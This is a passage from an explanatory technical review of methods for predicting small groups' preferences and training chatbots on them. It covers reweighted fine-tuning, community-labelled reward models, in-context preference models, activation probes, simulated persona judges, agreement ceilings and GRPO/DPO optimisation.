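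A higher figure in the last column does not always mean a better predictor, as the row for filtering alone shows. That predictor was right on 63% of the disagreeing pairs, but it trained only on pairs where the general model was wrong, so it could do well in training by learning to contradict the general model. Reversing the general model's answer at random 63% of the time would give almost exactly the same results, with 63% in the last column and 37% in the one before.

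The weighting is there because the strongest disagreements may be errors or skewed views. For example, one of the most extreme answers in the data is about slicing a cheesecake and ends in stray program code.

The general model also makes mistakes. One Canadian participant asked how to start learning Japanese and whether they were too old. They preferred a polite, encouraging reply to one that began "I am 58 and have always wanted to learn a new language", but the general model scored the second reply 6.25 points higher. With β at 1, the formula gives this pair a weight of 0.002, which nearly removes a sensible judgement from training because of the general model's large error. An organisation using this method should read its most heavily discounted pairs before training, which would take an afternoon for a set of 500 comparisons.

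The choice of pairs affects accuracy, which was 63.7% with the filter and 60.3% when the researchers kept the same number of pairs at random and weighted them in the same way. Lowering τ from 0.9 to 0.1 raised accuracy on the disagreeing pairs from 21% to 54% but cut overall accuracy from 61% to 46%. A group can therefore decide how far its predictor should depart from general opinion, though large departures cause more errors on other pairs.

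The general model in these experiments was fairly small and old. When the researchers repeated the work with a newer model of 8 billion parameters, it scored 62.6% at the start, 62.9% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 63.0% with the best version of their method. They suggest that the larger model overfits when it has few pairs to learn from. It is also possible that much of the older model's gain came from correcting general weaknesses that the newer model did not have. Either way, an organisation that starts from a good general reward model should expect a smaller improvement than in the headline results.

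### Telling one model which group is judging

A developer can also train one predictor on many groups' judgements, with the group's name as part of the input. The predictor learns from all the groups' data what makes an answer good, and uses the name to adjust for how each group differs.

*ComPO* applies this to 187 Reddit communities in five subject areas: finance, science, history, politics, and gender and sexuality. The researchers put the community's name in front of the question and changed nothing else. They took preference pairs from upvotes. Early comments collect more votes because more people see them, so the researchers counted one comment as preferred to another only if it was posted later and got at least twice as many upvotes.

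Adding the name raised the reward models' accuracy only slightly, from 63.3% to 64.5% on gender and sexuality, from 63.4% to 64.2% on politics, and from 66.1% to 66.2% on science.

The effect was larger when the researchers used DPO to train a model to write answers. They asked GPT-4 which of two answers would get more upvotes in the community. It chose the answer from the model given the community's name over the answer from a model trained without names 55% of the time on gender and sexuality, 60% on politics and 62% on history. Training the model only to imitate popular comments with the name attached made little difference in most areas, so the gain came from training on comparisons.

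A label might improve a model's answers for reasons unrelated to the community, so the researchers also gave the finished model the name of a random community from the same area. If the choice of name had no effect, these answers would have beaten answers written with the right name half the time. They won 41% of the time on politics, 44% on history and science, 46% on gender and sexuality, and 48% on finance. The model had evidently learned something about particular communities, though not much about the financial ones. The right name helped less when the question already made clear which community it came from.

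Human raters preferred the model with names to the one without by 47% to 37%, with the rest tied. The gap was widest for r/Conservative, at 51% to 28%, and results for history were mixed. The raters resembled each community's members (for r/AskWomen, they were women who use Reddit), but only 58% used the community in question at least occasionally. They were also guessing what would get upvotes, so the result is weaker evidence of approval than members' own choices would be.

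The main attraction for a small organisation is that it can mix its comparisons with public ones and leave the rest of the training unchanged. But some of the Reddit communities supplied tens of thousands of pairs, and most of the test questions came from these large communities. The averages are therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work for a group with 500 comparisons, whose name might have almost no effect when mixed with a million other comparisons. The developer could repeat the group's pairs more often in training, but the model might then memorise them.

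### Inferring preferences from examples

A predictor that has learned one label per group needs more training for each new group. Alternatively, developers can train a predictor on many groups to infer a group's preferences from a few examples, then show it the new group's examples without further training.

*Group Preference Optimization* introduced a version of this in 2023. A small separate network receives some of a group's scored answers and predicts the scores of others. In each training step, the researchers picked a group, split its data at random into *m* examples and some targets, and adjusted the network to maximise

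$$\mathbb{E}_{g,m}\Big[\sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\log p_\theta\big(y_i^g\mid x_i,\;x_{1:m},\,y_{1:m}^g\big)\Big]$$

where *x_i* is a numerical representation of a question and answer, and *y_i^g* is group *g*'s score for it. The researchers removed the information about position that such networks normally receive, so the order of the examples makes no difference. After training, the network needs no further adjustment for a new group.

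On opinion surveys, the method beat the best alternative by 7.1% for 22 American demographic groups and by 8.4% for 14 countries. The alternatives included prompting with examples and training a separate reward model for each group. But the network was predicting how a group would divide its answers to multiple-choice questions, which is much simpler than judging a page of advice. Oh and colleagues later compared the method with their own on survey data from four countries. It scored 83.3 out of 100 for similarity to the real answers, against 83.0 for the general reward model and 89.7 for their method. They picked those four countries because their method did well there, so the comparison favours it.

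Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, put the examples directly into the reward model's input. The model reads up to 64 comparisons, each with a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, and then scores a new answer. It produces two numbers for each answer, a utility *u* and a confidence *s*. For a new pair, these give a predicted probability μ that the first answer wins and a concentration κ that expresses how much evidence the prediction has behind it:

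$$\mu=\sigma(u_1-u_2),\qquad \kappa=\mathrm{softplus}(s_1)+\mathrm{softplus}(s_2)+1$$

where softplus(*s*) = log(1 + *eˢ*), which keeps κ positive. Together, μ and κ describe a whole distribution of possible win probabilities. A penalty in training pulls this distribution towards one that treats every probability as equally likely, and the pull weakens as the number of examples grows. With the settings the researchers chose, the best possible μ for a training pair is about 0.92 with one example and 0.99 with eight. An ordinary Bradley–Terry loss has no such limit and rewards ever larger score gaps.

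On a general test of reward models, the method's accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64, about the same as the 70.2% that an ordinary reward model trained on the same kind of data gets with no examples. The method's advantage is that it can adapt when the preferences change. When Hong and colleagues reversed the examples to favour the more harmful or dishonest answers, the model followed the reversed preference up to 89% of the time. When they reversed only some of 64 examples, the share of new pairs on which the model followed the reversal was, on average, within 8 percentage points of the share of examples reversed.

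Reversal is an extreme change but easy to recognise, because every example shows the same change. A nurses' union agrees with general opinion on most pairs and differs on a few subjects, and a random sample of 64 of its comparisons may include none on those subjects. Hong and colleagues did not test the method on judgements from a real group like this. Being so easy to steer also makes the predictor a security problem, since anyone who can replace 64 examples can reverse it.

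There is a theoretical argument that examples of this sort can mislead however many a group supplies. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, studied a simplified one-layer network that receives a new person's choices and predicts the next one. They assume that the person's reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, with weights θ. As the examples multiply, everything that reaches the network's prediction about this person converges to an average,

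$$m(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\tanh\big(\tfrac12\phi^\top\theta\big)\,\phi\big]$$

where φ is the difference between the two answers' features. The network multiplies this average by a fixed matrix that it learned in training. To be right about everyone, the matrix would have to recover θ from *m*(θ), but tanh flattens out for strong preferences, and no single matrix can undo that for both mild and strong ones.

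Suppose the two answers in each example pair differ by one unit in one feature, and the matrix suits people who give every feature a weight of 1. A new judge gives accuracy a weight of 3 and brevity a weight of 1. The network estimates these weights at about 2 and 1, so it sometimes ranks a short answer above a more accurate one when the judge would choose the more accurate one, and more examples don't help.

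Sun and colleagues address this by recording how long each choice takes. People decide faster when they have a stronger preference, so response times preserve information about preference strength that tanh compresses. They prove that adding response times removes the bias in their model, and report large improvements on simulated data and records of human decisions.

The paper describes the failure as a limit of yes-or-no comparisons even for expressive networks, but its theorem shows only that one simple architecture uses the data badly. A deeper network might do better. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, ordinary logistic regression recovers the weights from the same comparisons, given enough of them. Response times are still worth recording, because a web form can log them easily and nobody can reconstruct them afterwards.

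### Stretching 500 comparisons to 50,000

When a language model processes an answer, each of its layers produces thousands of internal numbers called activations. If good and bad answers produce different activations, a very simple classifier may need only a few hundred examples to learn to distinguish them. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) used this approach to generate 50,000 automatic comparisons from 500 human ones.

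They ran the preferred and rejected answers through a model, took the activations *h* at the last word from layers just past the middle, and fitted a linear probe:

$$f(h)=\sigma(Wh+b),\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\sum_i\big[\log f(h_i^+)+\log\big(1-f(h_i^-)\big)\big]$$

The probe has one weight per activation, so fitting it takes under a minute on one graphics processor. The probe then scored both answers in each of 50,000 pairs without human labels. The higher-scoring answer was marked as preferred, and the model was trained on these labels with DPO or a similar method. An organisation can produce such unlabelled pairs cheaply by sampling two answers to each of many prompts.

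The probes matched the human label 57–62% of the time on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. The figures for two other datasets were 60–63% (UltraFeedback) and 75–80% (Nectar). Small models prompted to judge the pairs did no better than chance. A larger classifier trained on the same 500 labels did slightly worse than the probe on HH-RLHF and clearly worse on UltraFeedback (57% against 62%), but clearly better on Nectar (86% against 75%). A group with 500 labels could reasonably try both and keep whichever does better on comparisons held back from training.

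The more important comparison is with training directly on the 500 human labels. When another language model judged the results on HH-RLHF, the version trained on 50,000 probe labels won more often than the version trained on 500 human labels for four of the five models tested, by 47% to 29% for the largest. For most of the models, direct training needed between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels to overtake the probe, so 500 judgements used to train a probe are worth perhaps twice as many used directly. Training the probe on more than 500 judgements brought only small gains.

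Models trained with DPO on the probe's labels clearly lost to models trained directly on all 50,000 human labels, and human raters confirmed this in a small study. Under IPO, a variant of DPO designed to overfit less, the probe-trained models often won, and raters preferred their answers by 76% to 19% in one test. Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that IPO copes well with noisy labels, but their other results make this doubtful. On Nectar and UltraFeedback, IPO models trained on probe labels usually lost to IPO models trained on random labels, in several cases by more than four to one. Something has probably gone wrong in training when random labels beat informative ones, so a win over human labels under the same conditions is not good evidence for the probe.

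The results with DPO are more consistent, and the researchers improved them with label smoothing, which calculates the training loss as if a certain share of the labels were wrong. When they raised that share from 0 to 0.4, the smallest model lost 33% of its comparisons with the one trained on 50,000 human labels, down from 63%, mostly because defeats became ties.

The 50,000 labels contain no more information about the group than the 500 judgements did. They apply the probe's one rule to many more prompts and repeat its errors. On Nectar, the probe's mistakes were mostly on pairs of answers with very different lengths, which suggests that it had partly learned to predict preferences from length. If the 500 judgements came from one faction, all 50,000 labels will reflect that faction's preferences. The probe is also 5 to 15 points less accurate when classifying a single answer as good or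 bad than when comparing two, so it is poorly suited to deciding whether an answer is acceptable.

Galatolo and Beloucif also looked at which version of a model to probe. On the standard datasets, further training on human preferences generally pushed the activations of preferred and rejected answers further apart. On PRISM, whose participants come from many countries, preferred and rejected answers had distinct average activations in the model that had only learned to continue text, but the difference was much smaller or gone in the finished chatbot. They infer that training on mainstream preferences can erase the features that other groups' preferences depend on.

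If that is right, an organisation with unusual views should fit its probe to an early version of an open model rather than to the finished chatbot. The evidence is thin because it rests mainly on plots of the activations rather than a comparison of probe accuracy on the two versions. One test did cover a specific group, PRISM participants aged 18 to 24 in Africa. In six of eight set-ups, a model trained with the probe wrote answers closer to the group's preferred ones than a model trained on all the group's labels did. The test measured closeness by text similarity, which reflects style more than whether these participants would have approved of the answers.

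### Learning from what a community accepts

Some communities cannot rate replies, or should not be asked to. For example, comparing hundreds of possible replies to a person in distress could harm members of an eating disorder forum. In *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, Gerard and Volkova (2026) instead tried to infer preferences from the replies that such communities already post, keep and respond to.

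They turn every post and reply into a list of numbers, an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. To score a candidate reply *x* to a post *h*, the method finds the 150 most similar past posts and measures how near the candidate is to the replies that those posts received:

$$\text{score}(x\mid h)=\log\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x-x_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

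Here *x_j* are the past replies, *k* is their number and σ sets how quickly the influence of a reply fades with distance. A candidate scores highly if the community has often said similar things in similar situations. The researchers use the scores to mark one of two candidates as preferred and then train with DPO.

The first test of the scores used seven Reddit communities where upvotes show which of two replies members liked better. Without using any votes, the method picked the more popular reply 64% of the time on average, against 72% for a reward model trained on them. It nearly matched that model on r/askhistorians (72% against 74%) but fell far short on r/asksocialscience (64% against 80%). Its average accuracy was only 57% when it compared candidates with a random sample of all replies instead of only replies to similar posts. The method did better where the votes were more lopsided.

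The pool of past replies in this test included both popular and unpopular ones, so the score measured how typical a reply was of everything people posted. Typical replies happened to be more popular. The score predicts preferences poorly in a community that values a rare kind of answer, such as the one expert reply among twenty guesses.

Gerard and Volkova then trained models for eating disorder communities on three platforms and for communities on the Russian network VK that document a conflict. Three language models, which had been checked against human experts on 200 examples, judged the outputs for relevance and authenticity. They preferred the new models to the untuned one 72–81% of the time, but to models trained only to imitate the community's posts just 54–58% of the time. The simpler method of imitation therefore gave most of the improvement over the untuned model.

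Gerard and Volkova warn that acceptance "should not be treated as normative endorsement or consent". A reply may survive because moderators were busy, the platform promoted it or the people it hurt had left. Silent members contribute nothing to the score, and an organised minority can shift it by posting or voting together. In an eating disorder forum, a reply can sound entirely authentic and still encourage the disorder. Gerard and Volkova advise against using the method for communities that are small, polarised or changing quickly, or that have harmful norms, and say these still need explicit human judgements.

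That excludes many of the groups that have few ratings. The method suits a large, stable forum better than an advocacy organisation with 80 members. The organisation might have an archive of letters that its staff approved before sending, which is closer to real endorsement than a surviving forum post, but none of these experiments tested such an archive.

### Reading accuracy when judges disagree

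Nearly all the accuracies above lie between 55% and 75%, and guessing would get 50%. They look low partly because the judges disagree with each other. On HH-RLHF, two judges choose the same answer only about 63% of the time. Galatolo and Beloucif treat this figure as a ceiling and conclude that their probe, at 57–62%, has nearly reached it.

But agreement between two judges is not the ceiling for a predictor. Let *p* be the share of the group that prefers the first answer in a pair. Two random members agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². The best possible predictor always picks the majority's answer, and it agrees with a random member with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger. This is never lower and is usually higher, because only one of the two parties is now an unreliable individual. If agreement between judges averages *a* over all pairs, the ceiling *c* lies in the range

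$$a\;\le\;c\;\le\;\frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

If judges agree with one another 63% of the time (*a* = 63%), the ceiling on a predictor's accuracy is between 63% and 75%. It is 63% if the judges are unanimous on about a quarter of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 75% if they split three to one on every pair. The InstructGPT judges agreed about 73% of the time, which puts the ceiling between 73% and 84%. The InstructGPT reward models' accuracy of 72% could therefore be anywhere from about 1 to about 12 points below the ceiling.

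*TripScore* (2025), which scores travel plans written by language models, gives a formula for correcting a model's accuracy for the judges' noise. It assumes that every item has one right answer and that all judges miss it equally often, which corresponds to the top of the range. With two options, if a judge is right with probability *q* and the model agrees with judges at a rate *A*, the model is right with probability

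$$\frac{A+q-1}{2q-1}$$

If judges agree 63% of the time, *q* is about 0.75. A probe that matches them on 60% of pairs would then pick the majority's answer on about 70% of pairs, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. At the bottom of the range, where the judges are either unanimous or evenly split on each pair, the same 60% would mean that the probe was right on 88% of the unanimous pairs. The assumption of one right answer also fails for a group with factions, because their disagreements are not noise.

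An organisation can measure how much its members agree only by having several of them judge the same pairs. In *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of preferences about AI-generated graphic design, five designers rated each pair. The researchers estimated the ceiling on a predictor's accuracy as the average share of designers on the majority side, which was 74%. This figure is too high because five people can't divide evenly. Even if all five chose at random, the majority side would hold 69% of them on average. The researchers recommend reporting accuracy separately for close and lopsided pairs, which is more informative than a single ceiling. Errors on pairs that split the panel 3–2 matter little, while errors on unanimous pairs show that the predictor has missed something the whole group cares about.

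Nobody can calculate a ceiling for PRISM in this way, because each participant rated answers in their own conversations and no two people judged the same pair. The 63.4% that Oh and colleagues reached might be close to the best possible or far below it.

Small groups also can't measure a predictor's accuracy precisely. If an organisation holds back 200 of its 500 comparisons for testing and the predictor gets 63% of them right, the margin of error is about 7 points either way. That is precise enough to show that the predictor beats guessing, but not to detect the 1.3-point difference between ordinary fine-tuning and Oh and colleagues' tuned method. The organisation would have to choose between them on other grounds, such as cost or how well each predictor does on the few questions its members care about most.

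## Using a prompted language model in place of the group

Collecting even 500 comparisons takes time. The quickest predictor to set up needs none, because the developer only describes the group to a general model and asks how a member would judge. A nurses' union could put "You are a ward nurse and a union member" before every prompt and start scoring drafts the same afternoon.

With a reward model, the developer adds the description *d* to the prompt *x* and uses the score *r*(*d* + *x*, *y*) in place of *r*(*x*, *y*). With an ordinary language model, the developer asks which answer a member would prefer, or how a member would rate an answer from A to E. The developer then uses the probabilities the model gives to the five letters to predict how members' ratings would be distributed. A language model prompted like this is called a *simulated judge*.

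Researchers check either kind by having real members of the group judge the same texts. Because members disagree, it is usually fairest to compare the predicted division of opinion with the real one.

### Describing the group to a reward model

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on 493 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. Elle had each model score every possible answer to a question, then turned the scores into predicted shares:

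$$D_M(\omega\mid q)=\frac{\exp r(q,\omega)}{\sum_{c\in C}\exp r(q,c)}$$

Here ω is one of the possible answers *C* to question *q*. If a model scores "a very good thing" 1 point above "a somewhat good thing", it predicts 2.7 times as many people choosing "very good". Elle compared these shares with the real answers of 60 demographic groups, using an alignment score:

$$\mathcal{A}(D_M,D_G;Q)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-\frac{W\big(D_M(q),D_G(q)\big)}{N-1}\right)$$

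*D_G* is the group's actual distribution of answers, and *N* is the number of answers on the scale. *W* measures how far the predicted shares would have to move along the scale to match the actual ones. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the model and the group are at opposite ends of every scale.

How closely the answers matched people's depended mostly on which model was used. On PRISM, where Elle used a different distance because the answers have no order, alignment with all participants ranged from 0.73 for one reward model to 0.93 for another. But the models tended to rank the groups similarly by alignment. On the survey questions, the average rank correlation between two models' orderings was 0.67, where 1 would mean identical orderings. The orderings were most similar for income groups (0.91), parties (0.83) and age groups (0.80), and much less similar for education (0.42)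 and ethnicity (0.30). The models were closest to people from the American South with less formal education, and further from some religious groups and people with strong political views. Switching to another of these models therefore may not help a group that one represents badly. The pattern is weaker on PRISM, where the correlations within categories ranged from 0.08 to 0.66.

Part of the ordering may result from how alignment is measured. Suppose a group divides 40, 30, 20 and 10 over four answers. A reward model that scores all four answers equally gets an alignment of 0.83, while one that picks the group's favourite but gives it 90% gets only 0.70. The equal-scoring model would get 0.57 with a group that divides 85, 10, 5 and 0. Groups with strong shared views can therefore look badly represented because the model spreads its predictions evenly.

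Elle also tested whether describing a group in the prompt would bring the scores closer to the group's views. The descriptions covered 12 traits and took three forms: a short biography ("I was born as a female"), an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and a survey question about the trait with its answer filled in. The effect sizes were 0.086, 0.148 and 0.064, where 0.1 is conventionally small. All three were statistically significant, but most models matched the group better without the description.

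The descriptions did not reliably remove stereotypes either. Elle used StereoSet, which pairs a sentence about a person with a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an irrelevant continuation. With a description added, two of the five models became more likely to score the stereotyped continuation above the anti-stereotyped one, one became less likely to, and two barely changed.

A likely reason for these failures is that general reward models learn from comparisons that don't describe the judge, so nothing in training teaches them to use such a description. *ComPO* trained models with community names in the input, and those models did respond to the names. Elle's models are also old and small by current standards, since most of the runs date from 2024 and the largest model has 13 billion parameters. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) audited reward models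 across nine attributes and also found that they agree with some groups more than others. It proposes repairing the reward model itself. For now, there is little reason to expect a general reward model to predict a group's judgements when given only a description of the group.

### Asking a language model to judge as a member

Language models are trained on a lot of text about groups such as nurses, conservatives and vegans, which they can draw on when a prompt names such a group. Very small models may still be useless as simulated judges, since Galatolo and Beloucif found that small models labelled pairs no better than chance.

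Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, had 23 open models rate texts for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness, and compared the predictions with 43,402 ratings from 971 people of known gender, age, race and education. With no group in the prompt, the models' predictions were closest to the ratings of White and college-educated people. That differs from Elle's result on education, so a developer shouldn't assume either ordering holds for a new task. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), which studies content moderation, reports that on three of its datasets, models were furthest from young men in sub-Saharan Africa and closest to women aged 30 to 50 in Oceania.

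Adding a description helped 10 of the 11 base models, which have only learned to continue text. Among the 12 models further trained to follow instructions, it helped five, left two unchanged and made five worse. Larger models matched people better overall, but the description helped them no more than it helped smaller models.

The averages hide differences between groups. On offensiveness, telling an instruction-tuned model to answer as a Black rater lowered its match with Black raters by 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is equivalent to moving 30% of the predicted ratings one more step away from the real ones. The table shows how far each group's real offensiveness ratings were from the overall average, and how far the description moved the models' ratings, also on a scale from 0 to 1:

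| Group in the prompt | Real difference | Shift caused by the description |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

The models exaggerated the real difference for Black raters by about half and showed a difference for women where there is almost none. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the prompt evokes a stereotype of who takes offence. As the models' ratings rose, they also tended to move away from the human ratings, so even a shift in the right direction could make the match worse.

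This matters less for a predictor that only compares answers, because a shift that is the same for every text cancels out. But the experiment did not test whether a description shifts every text's rating equally.

### Predicting what a community prefers

Race and gender are crude guides to anyone's opinions, and a profession or an online community may be easier to describe. Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, tested this with 12,149 questions from 6,919 Reddit communities. GPT-4o wrote a profile of each community's values from its 50 most popular posts and a profile of its style from the top comments in a thread. Seventeen models then used this material in four tasks:

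- pick the comment the community liked best, usually out of four
- predict how the community's approval divided among the comments
- write a reply that fits the community
- given a division of approval, identify the community it came from

Results for five of the models show how little success on one task carries over to another:

| Model | Picked the favourite | Correlation with the real order | Identified the community | Writing score |
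|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.3% | 0.15 | 82% | 206 |
| GPT-4o | 38.6% | 0.14 | 84% | 256 |
| Grok-4 | 37.3% | 0.17 | 82% | 479 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.5% | 0.01 | 29% | 812 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.6% | 0.04 | 47% | −166 |

The best model picked the favourite 40% of the time, where guessing would get about 25%. Votes are a noisy record of a community's taste, so even a perfect judge would fall well short of 100%. But the highest correlation was only 0.17, so the models predicted these communities' rankings of comments poorly.

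Three other language models compared replies with the profile to judge how convincing they were. They rated DeepSeek-R1's replies the most convincing by a wide margin, but DeepSeek-R1 was among the worst at picking what the community liked. An organisation that tries out a simulated member by chatting with it is running much the same test, so it may be impressed by a model that can't predict its members' choices.

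The high scores for identifying communities are also misleading. GPT-4o kept 92% of its accuracy when Lin and Wei removed the figures showing how approval was divided, so it was mostly relying on the comments' subject and wording.

Accuracy was lower for small communities, which are the most likely to lack ratings. It rose as the description became more detailed. A written profile worked better than the community's basic public information, and raw conversations worked better still. So a nurses' union would probably do better to paste in its members' old discussions than to write a paragraph about what nurses value.

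### Outsiders' ideas and missing variety

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, argue that the way language models learn causes two errors in simulated members' answers. Text that names a group is often written by outsiders, so a model told to speak as a member may repeat what outsiders think. Training also favours likely text, so the model repeatedly gives the typical answer.

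A study of 3,200 people and 16 identities tested whether language models prompted to answer as a member of a group sound more like that group or like outsiders imitating it. People wrote answers as themselves and as they imagined members of another group would answer, and the researchers compared both sets with answers from four models from 2023, including GPT-4. When the question was what life is like in America, the models' answers as a person with impaired vision were closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons, and their answers as a White person were closer in 23. In an answer about immigration, a model responding as a person with impaired vision mentioned being unable to "visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border".

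The answers also varied less than people's on nearly every measure. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-4 typically covered only three of five possible positions. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes output more random, made the answers nonsensical before they became as varied as people's. Prompting with a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of "a Black man" often brought answers closer to those of real Black participants, though it helped less for White participants.

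Wang and colleagues expect newer models to have the same faults as long as training works the same way. Their argument about outsiders' text is convincing, but their argument about variety is weaker, because the pretraining loss is lowest when a model reproduces the full range of continuations in its data, including rare ones. Later training is a more likely cause of the lack of variety. Occhipinti and colleagues found that base models spread their probability almost evenly over the five ratings, while instruction-tuned models put most of it on one or two.

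The misrepresentation almost disappeared when the task was to judge a text, such as whether a message is toxic. A preference predictor also judges texts, so the critique applies less strongly to it than to simulated interviews. However, the later offensiveness results show that stereotypes can still affect ratings.

A lack of variety is a more serious problem when the group has factions. A developer who samples 500 simulated nurses and finds that 90% prefer one draft has only learned how one model simulates nurses. Taking more samples reduces random noise but doesn't correct the model's errors about nurses.

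### Where simulation has done well

The better results come from giving the model real information about particular people. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports on an experiment in which J. S. Park and colleagues simulated individuals from interviews with them. They divided each simulation's accuracy by how consistently the person repeated their own answers two weeks later. Simulations based on interviews scored 0.83 on a general social survey, and adding the person's survey answers raised this to 0.86. Simulations given only demographic facts scored 0.74. On economic games the score was 0.66.

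More data does not always help, though. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) cites a finding that simulations built on long survey histories were no more accurate than those given demographics alone. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) describes evidence that shortening interview transcripts barely reduced accuracy, but that a summary of 500 survey answers did worse than the full record. Interviews may work better because people explain their reasons, which a model can apply to new questions. None of this work tested whether the simulated people would rank chatbot answers as the real ones do.

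Developers can also fine-tune the model on real answers. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026), each training example is one respondent's profile, a question and that person's answer. Lin and Wei fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on their Reddit data, and it predicted individuals' survey answers better than a model prompted with demographic facts.

Tuning seems to help most when the new questions closely resemble ones the group has already answered. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) simulated the average answer to three survey questions. For daily calorie intake, a model tuned on the same people's earlier answers to the same question was off by 7%, while prompted models were off by more than 80%. Reusing the previous day's figures gave an error of 8%. For a new question about the Supreme Court,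 a model tuned on the panel's answers to other questions was off by 63%, and prompted models were off by 20–31%.

Simulated judges can also match people when the question is fairly objective. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) compared a language model with three residents of Singapore on 100 judgements of simulated Singaporeans. The model agreed with the residents as much as they agreed with each other on which answer was better overall (0.57 against 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Its agreement with them on whether an answer sounded authentic was only 0.32.

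### How many real judgements a check needs

If an organisation only needs an average, such as the share of a chatbot's replies that members would approve of, about 100 real answers can correct the simulated ones. Krsteski and colleagues used this estimate:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda\hat y_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(y_j-\lambda\hat y_j\big)$$

The first term averages the simulated answers *ŷ* for *N* people. The second adds the average difference between real and simulated answers for *n* people whose real answers *y* are known. The weight λ sets how much the simulation counts. Suppose simulated nurses approve of 80% of replies. On 100 replies that real nurses also judged, the simulated nurses approved of 78 and the real nurses approved of 60, a difference of 18 percentage points. With λ at 1, the corrected estimate is 80% − 18% = 62%.

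With 100 real answers and the best λ, the average error fell from 35–86% to 3–5%. Nearly all of that accuracy came from the real answers. Adding the simulation improved the estimate as much as 14 more real answers would have in the best case, and about six or fewer in every other case. With λ at 1, the estimates were less precise than those from the 100 real answers alone. The correction applies only to the average, so it can't correct the errors of a predictor that has to score each answer separately.

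For that use, the organisation needs to know whether the simulated judge is as good as another member. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, propose a test that needs at least three human judgements of each text. It measures how well the people agree, replaces one person's judgement of each text with the model's, and measures agreement again. The model passes if

$$R_m+0.1\,(1-R_h)>R_h$$

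with 95% confidence. *R_h* is the agreement among people, *R_m* is the agreement with the model included, and both are 0 at chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. If people agree at 0.4, the figure with the model included has to stay above 0.34.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets without specifying a group in the prompt. Models passed in 35% of cases with a standard prompt and in 47% when each used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the datasets, but no model passed on persuasiveness or loneliness. About 100 texts were often enough for the test. The researchers recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because even random answers can pass when agreement is much lower. For choices between two equally common options, an agreement of 0.2 means that two members pick the same answer 60% of the time.

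A model can pass when tested against the whole group and still fail when tested against part of it. On a dataset about chatbot safety, four models passed with all raters pooled, but only one also passed within each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

A reasonable rule is to use a simulated judge only if it passes this test within every faction that matters, on the kind of text it will score. The test takes about 300 judgements per faction, three on each of 100 texts. Many of the texts should cover subjects where the group differs from general opinion. The organisation should also run the same model without the description of the group. If it does equally well, its judgements are general rather than specific to the group named in the prompt.

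For an organisation with two factions, checking the simulated judge takes 600 judgements, more than the 500 that Galatolo and Beloucif used to train their probe. Simulation therefore saves work mainly when the organisation has far more text to score than its members could read. If the simulated judge fails the check, the organisation can still use those judgements to train its own predictor.

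## Optimising a model against the predictor

Optimising a chatbot against a preference predictor moves its output towards answers the predictor scores highly, including those it overrates. A predictor trained on a few hundred judgements overrates many answers, so the developer has to decide which optimisation method to use and how strongly to optimise.

### Four ways to use the score

Reinforcement learning is the standard route. In one common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy writes several answers to each prompt, and training compares each answer's score with the others. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, give the quantity that drives it, the advantage of answer *i*:

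$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)+\eta}$$

Here *G* is the number of answers, and η is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely. Suppose three answers score 2.00, 2.01 and 2.02. Their advantages are about −1.2, 0 and 1.2, the same as if they had scored 0, 3 and 6. The policy therefore learns as much from a tiny difference in score as from a large one, which is a drawback when the predictor's scores are rough.

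The developer can instead have the predictor label pairs of answers and train the model on them with DPO. According to *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), the most common way to build such pairs is to sample several answers from one model and choose a preferred and a rejected one. In the online version, the developer keeps sampling new pairs from the policy as it changes. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, sampled two new answers per prompt, had the predictor compare them in both orders, and discarded the pair if the two verdicts conflicted. This removes pairs where the predictor's verdict depended on which answer came first.

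*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* trained models with DPO and GRPO on human ratings of toxicity and emotional awareness. DPO's improvement was about eight times as large as GRPO's on toxicity and three times as large on emotional awareness. A gap that wide may partly reflect how the researchers set up GRPO.

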